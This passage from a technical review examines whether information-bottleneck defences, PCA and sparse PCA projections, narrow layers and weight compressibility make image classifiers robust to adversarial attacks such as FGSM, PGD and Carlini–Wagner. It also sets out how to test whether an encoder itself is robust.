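Researchers have continued to propose information bottleneck defences since the re-evaluation. Tests of these defences should at least use an attack stronger than a few gradient steps and, if the encoder samples its features, average the attack's gradients over many samples. Popovic and colleagues showed that without this averaging, noise can make a network look more robust when it has become less robust.

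Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, replaced the noise with a second network that estimates how much information the features hold, and trained the encoder to lower that estimate. Their MNIST encoder has ten features. Because it is deterministic, an attack on it does not need to average over noise. But they tested it only with FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and DeepFool (which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it), not with PGD.

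Under FGSM at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, Zhai and Zhang's model kept 72.1% accuracy, compared with 36.1% for dropout, 16.4% for VIB and 7.9% for an ordinary network. The low figure for VIB conflicts with the results of Alemi and colleagues, who had found VIB more robust than dropout. The attack itself may also have been unreliable. When Zhai and Zhang tripled the budget of the targeted attack from 0.1 to 0.3, the dropout network's accuracy fell only from 27.5% to 26.3%.

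CausalIB builds on VIB and samples its features. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) added a penalty on differences in how the output responds to different draws of noise. They gave the re-evaluation's finding about masked gradients as a motivation. The table shows accuracy in per cent under FGSM and 20 steps of PGD. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

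| Model | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 66.06 | 41.84 | 25.88 | 3.98 |
| CausalIB | 81.07 | 53.71 | 50.81 | 14.06 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.31 | 69.84 | 56.43 | 41.87 |

On MNIST, CausalIB does slightly better than adversarial training under FGSM but 16 points worse under PGD. On FashionMNIST, the gap between them grows from 6 points under FGSM to 28 under PGD. PGD, the stronger attack, thus lowers accuracy much more for CausalIB than for the adversarially trained network, and there is little reason to think the decline ends at 20 steps. If each step followed a single random draw, averaging over several draws could lower the accuracy of CausalIB and VIB further. More restarts could also lower it, since they reduced VIB's accuracy to zero at ε = 0.2 in the re-evaluation.

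*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023), by contrast, uses no sampling. It replaces mutual information with a simpler measure of statistical dependence, applies that measure to several layers, and removes the 5% of feature channels in the last convolutional layer that are least related to the label. The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10 against five attacks at 8/255: FGSM, a variant of FGSM with momentum, PGD, FAB and Carlini–Wagner. Adding IB-RAR to adversarial training raised the accuracy of a 16-layer network by an average of 3.07 points across the five attacks.

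Without adversarial training, the same network kept 35.86% accuracy under PGD, which uses ten steps by default. This figure comes from the standard attack, not the one Xu and colleagues designed specifically for IB-RAR. It is weak evidence of robustness, because the deterministic networks in the re-evaluation had scored even higher under 20 steps of PGD and then fallen to zero. At least one of the five attacks also worked badly. On an adversarially trained 18-layer network without IB-RAR, Carlini–Wagner lowered accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, while a single FGSM step lowered it to 48.60%.

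Other work has tried to approximate the objective more accurately. In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) added a term that discourages overconfident predictions. They trained the new layers on features from a fixed ImageNet network and attacked the resulting model with FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. The model drew z once for each prediction, so a single unusual draw could decide whether an attack counted as successful.

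The results for the undefended network show that the FGSM test was unreliable. FGSM succeeded on 68.9% of images at ε = 0.1 but on only 67.7% at ε = 0.5. The success rate of the best possible attack cannot fall as the budget grows, and at ε = 0.5 it should be close to 100%. At that budget, FGSM succeeded on 62.0% to 63.9% of images for the VIB models and on 64.3% to 66.4% for the models with the new bound. These reductions are small compared with the share of images for which FGSM missed an adversarial example on every model.

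Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) extended the information bottleneck in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* by also limiting how much information passes from the features to the predicted label. They compared their model with VIB and CEB over a wide range of settings and trained each model five times, which makes their comparison more thorough than many earlier ones. But for images they again used only the FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, and their model was less robust to Carlini–Wagner than VIB and CEB were. They left tests with PGD and AutoAttack to future work.

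## Do fewer feature dimensions make a classifier more robust?

Reducing the number of feature dimensions has made classifiers more robust in some experiments and less robust in others. The effect depends largely on which input directions the encoder discards and how strongly it amplifies the ones it keeps. The argument for compression is strongest when the data does not vary along the discarded directions.

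### Discarding directions that the data never use

Suppose every unaltered image lies in a linear subspace S, a flat region through the origin with fewer dimensions than the input space. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto S, which maps each input to the nearest point in S. Putting P in front of any classifier f gives a second classifier, f_P(x) = f(Px). The two give the same answer on every unaltered image, because there Px = x. For an altered image,

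P(x + δ) = x + Pδ and ‖Pδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

If δ fools f_P, then Pδ fools f, and Pδ is no longer than δ. Every successful attack on f_P therefore yields a successful attack on f within the same ℓ₂ budget, so the projection cannot lower robust accuracy. The projection may raise robust accuracy, because f can have adversarial examples outside S that stop working once P removes the part of the change outside S.

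This guarantee does not extend to ℓ∞, because a projection can increase the largest single change. Suppose an input has ten numbers and there are only two unaltered inputs, u = (3, 1, 1, …, 1) in class A and −u in class B. A classifier that answers A when x₁ is positive withstands any ℓ∞ budget below 3. First projecting the input onto the line through u makes the answer depend on the sign of 3x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ instead. This sum is 18 for u, and an attacker can lower it by 12 for each unit of budget, so a budget of 1.5 brings it to zero. The projection therefore halves the classifier's robustness under ℓ∞, although it raises the ℓ₂ distance to the boundary from 3 to about 4.24.

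### Why training leaves the unused directions open

The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of dimensions they occupy, and the ambient dimension, d, is the number of input values. When the ambient dimension is larger, an attacker can perturb inputs in directions the data don't occupy, and ordinary training does little to protect the classifier against this.

Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum w·x. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of the training image x. If all the training images lie in S, plain gradient descent only ever changes the part of w that lies in S, and the rest of w keeps its random starting value. The leftover part has no effect on clean accuracy, because it multiplies directions in which the images have no content. But an attacker can add content in those directions. (Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly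 at each step, would gradually remove the leftover part.)

The leftover part can make up most of the starting weight vector. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d and the data have intrinsic dimension m, the leftover part has length about √((d − m)/d). With 784 pixels and an intrinsic dimension of 50, that is 0.97, compared with 1 for the whole vector. For an ℓ∞ attack, what matters is the sum of the absolute values of the leftover weights, which grows with √d if m stays fixed. This fits the experiment in which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues copied pixels and found that vulnerability grew with √d, since copying pixels raises the ambient dimension but not the intrinsic one.

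Some directions in MNIST are almost unused because the border pixels of the images are nearly always black. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 principal components contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Adversarial examples typically had non-zero border pixels, and so differed from natural digits in these components. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference of this kind on CIFAR-10. A defence that removes unused directions may therefore work better on MNIST than on photographs.

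### Principal component analysis

In practice, compression has to discard some directions in which the data vary, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. The defence that Bhagoji and colleagues tested, which uses principal component analysis (PCA), has this limitation.

For a linear classifier on MNIST, keeping 80 components instead of all 784 pixels raised the ℓ₂ change needed to fool it on half the images from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. The best ℓ₂ attack on a linear model has an exact formula, so a weak search for attacks cannot explain the gain. Keeping fewer than about 60 components brought essentially no further robustness.

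At an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, an attack on the undefended linear classifier succeeded on 99% of images. When the classifier first projected images onto 80 components, attacks succeeded on 2% of images if the attacker didn't know about the projection and on 19.75% if the attacker did. Testing only with the uninformed attacker would have understated the defended classifier's vulnerability about tenfold.

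Bhagoji and colleagues then attacked a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows the attack's success rate in per cent when the attacker has full knowledge of the defence.

| Attack | Budget | All 784 pixels | 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, ℓ₂ | 1.0 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| One gradient step, ℓ₂ | 1.5 | 72.4 | 39.2 |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 41.6 | 10.1 |
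| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 0.11 | 91.6 | 48.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ₂ | 1.0 | about 65 | 29.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ₂ | 1.5 | about 90 | 63.8 |

The projection cuts the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest of the three, by more than half at a budget of 1.0 but by less than a third at 1.5. The gain is smaller still when measured by distance, since the budget needed to fool the network on 90% of images rises by 44%, from 1.5 to 2.16. The success rate climbs steeply with the budget, so a moderate increase in distance can halve the success rate at one well-chosen budget.

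Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with the same kind of network. They trained 26 models with between 9 and 784 components and searched for the smallest ℓ₂ change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Models with fewer than 25 components had lower clean accuracy, while those with more all reached at least 97%. The model with 25 components was the hardest to attack. The changes it required were, on average, nearly three times as large as those for the model with all 784.

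That supports the claim that compression can help, but the comparison uses a weak baseline. Almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the best of the 26 models, and such a network had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Changing the architecture would have made a digit classifier more robust than compressing the input did.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether projection would help a convolutional network. They projected each digit onto the top components and then mapped it back to 784 pixels, because a convolutional network needs an image rather than a list of components. With at least 25 components, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 99%, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain for a convolutional network. They suggested that PCA removes some of the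 local detail that convolutional layers rely on.

Another possible explanation is that convolution already constrains the weights along some of the unused directions. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each border pixel, and these receive almost no training if the pixel is always black. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so it processes the border with weights learned from the strokes in the middle. If so, PCA helped the fully connected network by fixing a weakness that the convolutional network had to a lesser degree. Neither paper tests this explanation.

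### Similar robustness without removing any dimensions

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried anti-whitening, a transformation that keeps all the principal components but shrinks those with little variance. At the setting they compared most closely with PCA, it multiplies each component by its variance. A component with a hundredth of another's variance then needs a thousand times the weight, instead of ten times, to have equal influence. Training from small starting weights is unlikely to produce such a large difference, so the weak component has little effect on the classifier's output.

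Under the one-step ℓ₂ attack at a budget of 1.0, anti-whitening reduced the success rate from 41.4% to 17.1%, about the same as PCA with 40 components. At a budget of 1.5, it reduced the rate from 72.4% to 34.4%, slightly below PCA's 39.2%. Clean accuracy was 97.3% with anti-whitening and 96.7% with PCA.

These models had very different values of k but similar measured robustness. This suggests that PCA helped by keeping the classifier from using low-variance directions, rather than by shortening the feature vector. The evidence is limited, because a single gradient step is a weak attack on a nonlinear network, and Bhagoji and colleagues report no Carlini–Wagner result for anti-whitening.

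They also point out that adding a linear layer and training it with the rest of the network does not have the same effect. Such a layer could learn the PCA projection, but ordinary training does not favor this projection, because the low-variance directions can still help classify the training images. A fixed projection and a trained narrow layer may therefore have the same k but very different robustness.

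### Sparse principal components

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, using the same number of features for both. In sparse PCA, each component has non-zero weights on only a few pixels. On MNIST, this was about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 39 out of 784.

They trained a small network with two hidden layers on between 100 and 200 components. Besides MNIST, they tested a two-class problem using greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. The PCA and sparse PCA versions had almost the same clean accuracy.

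The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, a 20-step attack with momentum, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Under FGSM on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% for PCA and above 95% for sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was close to random guessing for PCA and about 70% for sparse PCA. The gap was wider under the two iterative attacks. Sparse PCA also did better on the aeroplanes and frogs, where overall accuracy was lower.

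These white-box attacks used the gradient of the whole model, including the projection. This is appropriate because the projection is linear, so its exact gradient can be computed without a substitute backward pass or averaging. But Steunou and colleagues did not tailor an attack to the model, and they report no repeated restarts or training runs with different random seeds. Although nothing in the design suggests severe gradient masking, the robustness estimates could still be too high.

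Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage under Square Attack, much smaller than under the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack may have been too weak to separate the two models, or the gradient attacks may have worked less well on the sparse model, which would exaggerate its advantage. A stronger attack with several losses and restarts could distinguish between these explanations.

The direction of the ℓ∞ result still makes sense. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move a component spread evenly over 39 pixels by about 0.62, compared with 2.8 for the dense direction in the earlier example. The difference for the whole classifier may be smaller, because the head combines many components. With 100 components of 39 pixels each, the average pixel contributes to about five of them, so the final score can still depend on nearly every pixel.

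Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity should also help under ℓ₂ by making the projection less sensitive overall, but this does not follow from their definition. The components of ordinary PCA are perpendicular and have length 1, so a change to the image moves z by at most the length of that change. Sparse components also have length 1, but they need not be perpendicular. If two of them overlap, a change along their shared direction affects both features, and z can move further than the image did. Any advantage under ℓ₂ must therefore come from how the head uses the features or how well they separate the classes.

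The ℓ₂ experiments do show an advantage for sparse PCA, mainly on aeroplanes and frogs, but the largest budget was only 0.2. The undefended network of Bhagoji and colleagues still classified about a third of MNIST images correctly at a budget of 1.0, so tests up to 0.2 are weak evidence of how the models compare under larger changes.

Increasing the number of components from 100 to 200 had less effect than making them sparse. More components slightly improved clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness, consistent with the hypothesis. But Steunou and colleagues did not compare their models with an undefended network, so the study cannot show whether either kind of PCA was better than no compression. A convolutional baseline would have been especially useful given Carlini and Wagner's result.

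### When there are more classes than features

Using very few features can itself create a weakness. To represent ten classes with two features, an encoder has to place ten directions in a plane. At most two of them can be perpendicular to each other, so evidence for one class also counts for or against others.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It occurs when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap but are still distinct enough to be useful. (The research literature often calls these concepts features, but "feature" here still means one of the k numbers in z.) If concept i has direction vᵢ with length 1 and is present to degree aᵢ, the feature vector is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Measuring concept j along its own direction gives

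vⱼ·z = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. On natural inputs, most concepts are absent, so the sum is usually small. An attacker can choose a combination of concepts that makes it large.

Stevinson and colleagues studied this question in an artificial task with a known right answer. In the simplest version, each input is seven numbers between 0 and 1, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. A linear encoder reduces the seven numbers to two features, and a linear head turns those into seven scores.

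Suppose the seven class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and the encoder and head use the same directions. The input (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has evidence only for class 1, so class 1 is correct. Class 1 scores 0.5, and its neighbours on the circle, classes 2 and 7, each score 0.31. An attacker then raises the evidence for classes 3 and 4 from 0 to 0.15. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, so the true label has not changed. But its score drops to 0.33 while the score of class 2 rises to 0.37, so the model predicts class 2.

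The attacker added no evidence for class 2. Class 3 lies next to class 2 on the circle and points slightly away from class 1, while class 4 lies almost opposite class 1. Raising the evidence for classes 3 and 4 therefore moves z away from class 1 and towards class 2. A small increase in evidence for class 3 narrows the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2 more than twice as much as the same increase in evidence for class 2. If the model had seven features and seven perpendicular directions, the attacker's change would leave the score of class 1 at 0.5 and the score of class 2 at zero.

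Stevinson and colleagues derive the best ℓ₂ attack for such a model:

δ is proportional to Bᵀ(w_t − w_y)

Here B is the linear encoder, and w_t and w_y are the head's weight vectors for the wrong and correct classes. The average cosine similarity between the predicted changes and those PGD found was 0.97 for six classes and two features, 0.96 for 30 classes and ten features, and 0.92 for 90 classes and 30 features. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, and random changes gave 0.00.

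This close match shows that PGD worked well on these models, but by itself it does not show that superposition caused the vulnerability, because the formula applies to every linear encoder and head, whether or not the class directions overlap. Two other experiments are better evidence that it did. When the encoder had as many features as there were classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tested. When they kept the number of features fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

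The wider model has no adversarial examples partly because the task is artificial. With enough features, a linear model can represent the labelling rule exactly. Any change that alters its answer then also alters the true label, so it is not an adversarial example. No image classifier can rely on such an exact rule, so widening the feature vector to match the number of classes will not make one fully robust.

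The same experiments also measured how often attacks transferred between separately trained models. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, the models arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, the models learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Keeping the weights of a narrow encoder secret may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can train another on similar data.

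### Narrow layers in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the head of a vision transformer. The table shows results for several widths, averaged over five training runs. "Overlap" is the average absolute cosine between the weight vectors of two classes, so 0 would mean that all the vectors are perpendicular to each other.

| Data | Features | Clean accuracy, % | Overlap | Match with predicted attack |
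|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 58.7 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 79.0 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.4 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 66.3 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 66.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 67.9 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.2 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The last column covers classes that are neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target. For example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the head's weights alone and measured how well the predictions matched the actual effects of successful PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

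As the layer gets narrower, the classes overlap more and the side effects become easier to predict. Some of this increase in predictability would happen with almost any attack, however. With two features, any movement of z consists of two numbers, which determine how the scores of all ten classes change. Once an attack has moved z from one class towards another, the changes in the other eight scores are largely determined.

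These figures describe the form of successful attacks, and they support the idea that attacks on narrow models make use of overlapping classes. They don't measure how often attacks succeed, so they don't show that a narrower transformer has lower robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 models are also hard to compare fairly because clean accuracy falls by more than 30 points between ten features and two. On CIFAR-100, the drop from 100 features to 20 is about four points. Stevinson and colleagues report that a residual network kept more stable clean accuracy and showed the same trend in overlap.

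The number of features can also be a misleading measure of compression, because features need not all vary independently. The transformer has 384 features without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay on CIFAR-10, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in those features fell from 29 to 6. The match with the predicted attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it had with narrower layers.

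A classifier with more features than classes doesn't need to superpose its classes. For example, an encoder with 20 features has room for ten perpendicular directions, one for each digit. It may still superpose other concepts, such as strokes or textures, which are harder to study because nobody knows their directions in advance. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They also note that two heads of the same rank can have very different patterns of overlap, so the amount of compression does not determine the best attack.

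### Concentrating the same weight in fewer directions

Barsbey and colleagues study a different effect, which can occur even when there is plenty of room for every class. They look at how a layer's weight matrix W stretches its input. Each singular value of W is the factor by which it stretches one input direction. The largest is the most that the layer can magnify any small change, measured by ℓ₂ length.

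The Frobenius norm of the matrix, ‖W‖_F, measures its overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a Frobenius norm of 10. If all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1, and the layer magnifies nothing. If only four are non-zero, and those four are equal, each is 5. The layer then ignores changes in 96 directions but magnifies changes in the other four fivefold.

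Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose the r largest singular values account for all but a share τ of the sum of the singular values, and the smallest of these r is 1 − γ times the largest. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs,

largest singular value ≤ ((1 − τ) / (1 − γ)) · (√h / r) · ‖W‖_F

The bound rises when fewer directions dominate, when they contain more of the total, and when they are more unequal. It is an upper limit and can be far above the true value. For the layer with four equal singular values, the bound is 25 and the true value is 5. In this example, the true value, 10/√r, also rises as r falls, but more slowly than the bound.

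A similar bound covers ℓ∞ attacks on layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight. Barsbey and colleagues combine the layer bounds into one for the whole encoder, correcting for whether consecutive layers amplify the same directions. In small networks with two hidden layers, the combined bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the rise in loss under attack. The bound therefore seems useful for comparing such networks, even where its absolute value is too high.

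This kind of compression differs from shortening the feature vector. A layer can output k = 400 features while nearly all of its response is in ten directions, which makes the representation close to ten-dimensional. The analysis applies to low-dimensional encoders to the extent that training gives them the same unequal weights.

### Attacks on compressible networks

To test the mechanism in isolation, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which shrinks the small ones towards zero, and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, the networks became easier to compress and their accuracy under attack fell sharply.

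As the explanation predicts, the attacks' changes to the images also lined up increasingly with the directions that the layer stretched most, and the resulting movement of the features grew relative to the size of the features themselves. The fall in accuracy is therefore less likely to have come only from differences in how well the attack worked.

Keeping the norm constant is important because many compression methods also shrink the weights. Barsbey and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty used to remove neurons reduces sensitivity by shrinking the weights but increases it by concentrating the weight in fewer neurons. The increase eventually outweighs the reduction, but an experiment with only a mild penalty could show that compression improves robustness.

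They found the same general pattern in fully connected and residual networks on CIFAR-10, and in a vision transformer. Their main attack was an implementation of APGD. For networks with ordinary training, they used a quarter of the usual budget (2/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.125 under ℓ₂) so that robust accuracy would not fall to nearly zero for every model. For the fully connected and residual networks, they also divided robust accuracy by clean accuracy. This ratio fell too, so lower clean accuracy does not account for the whole decline.

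Adversarial training made all the networks more robust than ordinary training did, but the more compressible ones still did worse than the less compressible ones. In these experiments, PGD examples made up half of each training batch, and the test used the full budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. The remaining gap matters for proposals that combine a compact encoder with adversarial training, since the two may work against each other.

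In a more direct test of the encoder's role, Barsbey and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of compression, froze each encoder, and trained a new linear head for CIFAR-10. The models with more compressible encoders were again less robust. The new heads were all trained the same way on the same data, so the difference most likely came from the encoders, although each head was still fitted to its own encoder's features.

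More compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change fools the model on many different images. Increasing the size of all the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but did not make them more vulnerable to universal examples. These results fit the explanation, because a strongly amplified direction in an early layer is the same for every image.

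All these robust accuracies are upper estimates, so a stronger attack could reduce the gap between the compressible networks and the others. Barsbey and colleagues report the same qualitative results with other attacks and budgets, so the gap is less likely to be due to one badly chosen setting.

Removing neurons did not restore robustness. Under adversarial training, no pruned version of the compressible residual network did better than the original uncompressed one, on clean images or under attack. But when Barsbey and colleagues pruned both networks heavily, the compressible one kept much more of its accuracy and robustness. If a model has to be small, preparing it for compression can therefore be better than pruning an ordinary network, though the full-sized ordinary network is more robust than either.

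Two methods reduced the harm that pruning did to clean and robust accuracy. One limited how unequal the strongest neurons were during training, and the other pruned each layer according to how much of its weight would be lost, instead of removing the same share from every layer. Networks of the same size can therefore differ in robustness depending on how their weight is distributed.

### Why a projection and a trained narrow layer behave differently

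The PCA results and the compressibility results are compatible because PCA keeps the nonzero singular values constant, while the compressibility results keep the Frobenius norm constant. Every nonzero singular value of a PCA projection equals 1, so reducing k from 784 to 20 lowers the Frobenius norm from 28 to about 4.5 and leaves the largest singular value at 1. The attacker loses 764 directions and gains no amplification in the other 20. If the Frobenius norm stayed at 28, the 20 remaining singular values would each be about 6.3.

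The head can undo some of this benefit. A classifier with only 20 components may need larger weights to separate images that differ mainly in the discarded components. Uniform amplification does no harm by itself, because the head can cancel a factor of 6.3 that applies to every feature. But amplifying a few directions much more than the others matters when the classes are not equally far apart in those directions.

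Compressing the input also seems to stop helping beyond a certain point, which was around 60 components for the linear classifier of Bhagoji and colleagues and around 25 for the fully connected networks of Carlini and Wagner. Reducing k further discards information that the classifier needs. In a trained encoder, reducing k below the number of classes also makes it harder to keep the classes' directions apart, as in the models of Stevinson and colleagues.

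These explanations do not firmly establish why projection did not make a convolutional network more robust. Shared filters may already have kept attacks from exploiting the unused directions, but this has not been tested. The explanations also do not predict how robust a trained encoder with 20 features will be on a ten-class problem. Twenty features are enough to separate ten classes, but training may still make the encoder highly sensitive in a few directions.

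The experiments also don't test the two kinds of compression together. The PCA studies vary k directly but use fixed projections and mostly handwritten digits. Barsbey and colleagues use trained networks and photographs, but they vary how the weights are distributed rather than the length of the feature vector. They suggest that compression could block attacks along directions outside the data while making the same network more sensitive along those that remain, and they leave the combined effect to future work.

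## What evidence would show that the encoder itself is robust?

A classifier can withstand an attack for reasons unrelated to its encoder. Its head may produce logits so large that the gradient vanishes, or adversarial training may have protected the whole network equally. An evaluator can use strong attacks and proofs to assess whether the whole classifier is robust, but has to compare models that differ in only one respect to determine whether the encoder is the reason.

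### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a residual network computes 512 features, another layer reduces them to 16, and a linear head classifies the result. The first control is the same network without the narrow layer, so the head receives all 512 features. Everything else stays the same, including the training data, training schedule and attack code. Korshunova and colleagues used this kind of control in their re-evaluation and found that networks with no bottleneck could also look robust under a short attack.

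A single pair of models can't show a trend, so the evaluator should also train versions with, say, 4, 8, 64 and 256 features. If having fewer features makes the classifier robust, robust accuracy should rise as the layer narrows, at least until the layer is too narrow to separate the classes. A gain only at 16 features would more likely come from chance or from an attack that happened to work badly on that model.

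Another control replaces the trained layer with a fixed random projection from 512 numbers to 16 and trains the rest of the network around it. The rows of the random matrix should be perpendicular and have length 1, so that the projection doesn't amplify its input. If this network is just as robust as the original, the layer's width explains the gain, rather than the features it learned. A stochastic encoder also needs a control without noise, because noise can weaken an attack without making the model more robust.

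The models should have similar clean accuracy, since a model cannot be robust on an image it already gets wrong. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy only partly corrects for a difference. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and still gets 45 of them right under attack, while model B classifies 60 correctly and still gets 30 right. Both ratios are 50%. But B's 60 images may be the easiest ones. If they include all 45 that A gets right under attack, then A's robust accuracy on those 60 images is 75%, and B's is 50%. Comparing the models only on images that both classify correctly before the attack avoids this problem.

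Matching is hardest when one of the models has had adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

Each version also needs several training runs. Suppose five 16-feature networks keep 31%, 28%, 35%, 22% and 29% accuracy under attack, and five 512-feature networks keep 24%, 30%, 19%, 27% and 25%. The averages are 29% and 25%, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who trained only one network of each kind could have found the 16-feature network 16 points ahead or 8 points behind.

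### Fitting new heads to a frozen encoder

To test how much the encoder contributes, the evaluator can freeze its weights and replace the head with several new ones, each trained on ordinary images. The evaluator then has to rerun the attack on the full classifier with each new head. If the classifier stays about as robust as before, the encoder probably accounts for the robustness. If accuracy under attack collapses, the original head either made the model more robust or made its adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

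The control encoder should get new heads in the same way. A new head may also place its boundaries badly because it was never trained on the features of altered images. Training an extra head on adversarial examples, with the encoder still frozen, gives a better estimate of how robust a classifier built on this encoder can be.

Barsbey and colleagues found that their compressible encoders remained less robust when given new heads for another dataset. They also ran a test without training a head. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that maps images and text to the same feature space, on captioned photographs while encouraging sparse weights to different degrees. The model then classified ImageNet photographs by comparing their features with those of text describing each class. The more compressible versions were again less robust, and a badly fitted head can't explain this.

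A well-designed comparison can still give the wrong answer if the attack is weak. In *FUNN*, Vigouroux and Picard (2018) trained two autoencoders on MNIST at the same time, one to alter images and the other to reconstruct the originals. They then froze the second autoencoder's encoder and trained a new classifier on its features. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary autoencoder of similar design. Both classifiers had about 97% clean accuracy.

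After 50 steps, DeepFool under ℓ∞ fooled the ordinary model on every image and the new model on only 4.13%. With 200 steps, its success rate on the new model rose to 89.20%. Under ℓ₂, the success rate rose from 0.54% after 50 steps to 15.25% after 1,000, although the extra steps also made the changes to the images much larger. Vigouroux and Picard criticised other work on defences for rarely testing DeepFool with several numbers of steps.

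### How far the features move

An evaluator can also measure the encoder directly, by how far an attack moves the feature vector. Because the scale of z is arbitrary, the distance has to be relative to something that scales in the same way, such as the distance between classes:

relative displacement = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ / D

The centre of a class is the average feature vector of its unaltered images, and D is the median distance between the centres of two classes. Rescaling all the features changes both distances by the same factor, so the result stays the same. Dividing by the length of z would also cancel the scale, but adding a constant to every feature would then change the result, even though the head can undo that shift through its bias.

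The formula still depends on how the features are scaled relative to each other. Suppose two class centres differ by (4, 0) and an attack moves z by (0, 2), so the relative displacement is 0.5. If someone stretches the second feature tenfold and undoes this in the head, the displacement becomes (0, 20) and the ratio 5. The remedy is to measure both distances relative to the spread of the features within a class:

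‖v‖_S = √(vᵀ S⁻¹ v)

S is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the original spread was 1 in both features, stretching the second raises its spread to 10, and the ratio returns to 0.5. Any invertible matrix A that mixes the features also leaves the ratio unchanged, because v becomes Av, S becomes ASAᵀ, and A cancels out.

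The direction in which the attack moves z also matters. In this example, z moves at right angles to the line between the two centres, so it makes no progress towards the other class. The evaluator can measure that progress separately by dividing the distance z moves along the line by the distance between the centres.

Weak attacks are still a problem when measuring displacement, because the displacement an attack achieves is only a lower bound on the largest possible displacement. The evaluator should search for the largest displacement with an attack that maximises displacement as well as one that maximises the loss. If the encoder's gradients are masked, both attacks may move z only slightly and make a sensitive encoder look stable.

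*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) used a similar measure to compare 48 small MNIST networks. The measure was the average displacement of the last hidden layer's 64 features, divided by the median distance between pairs of unaltered images. Three networks had ordinary training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three single-step attacks, five budgets and three random seeds.

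The three attacks were FGSM, an ℓ₂ step along the gradient, and an "ℓ∞" step that scales the gradient until its largest entry equals ε. When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network with the attack used to train it, the networks that lost less accuracy had features that moved further. At the largest budget, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 17.3 points of accuracy, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM-trained ones. But the features of the ℓ∞-trained networks moved furthest when averaged over the three attacks.

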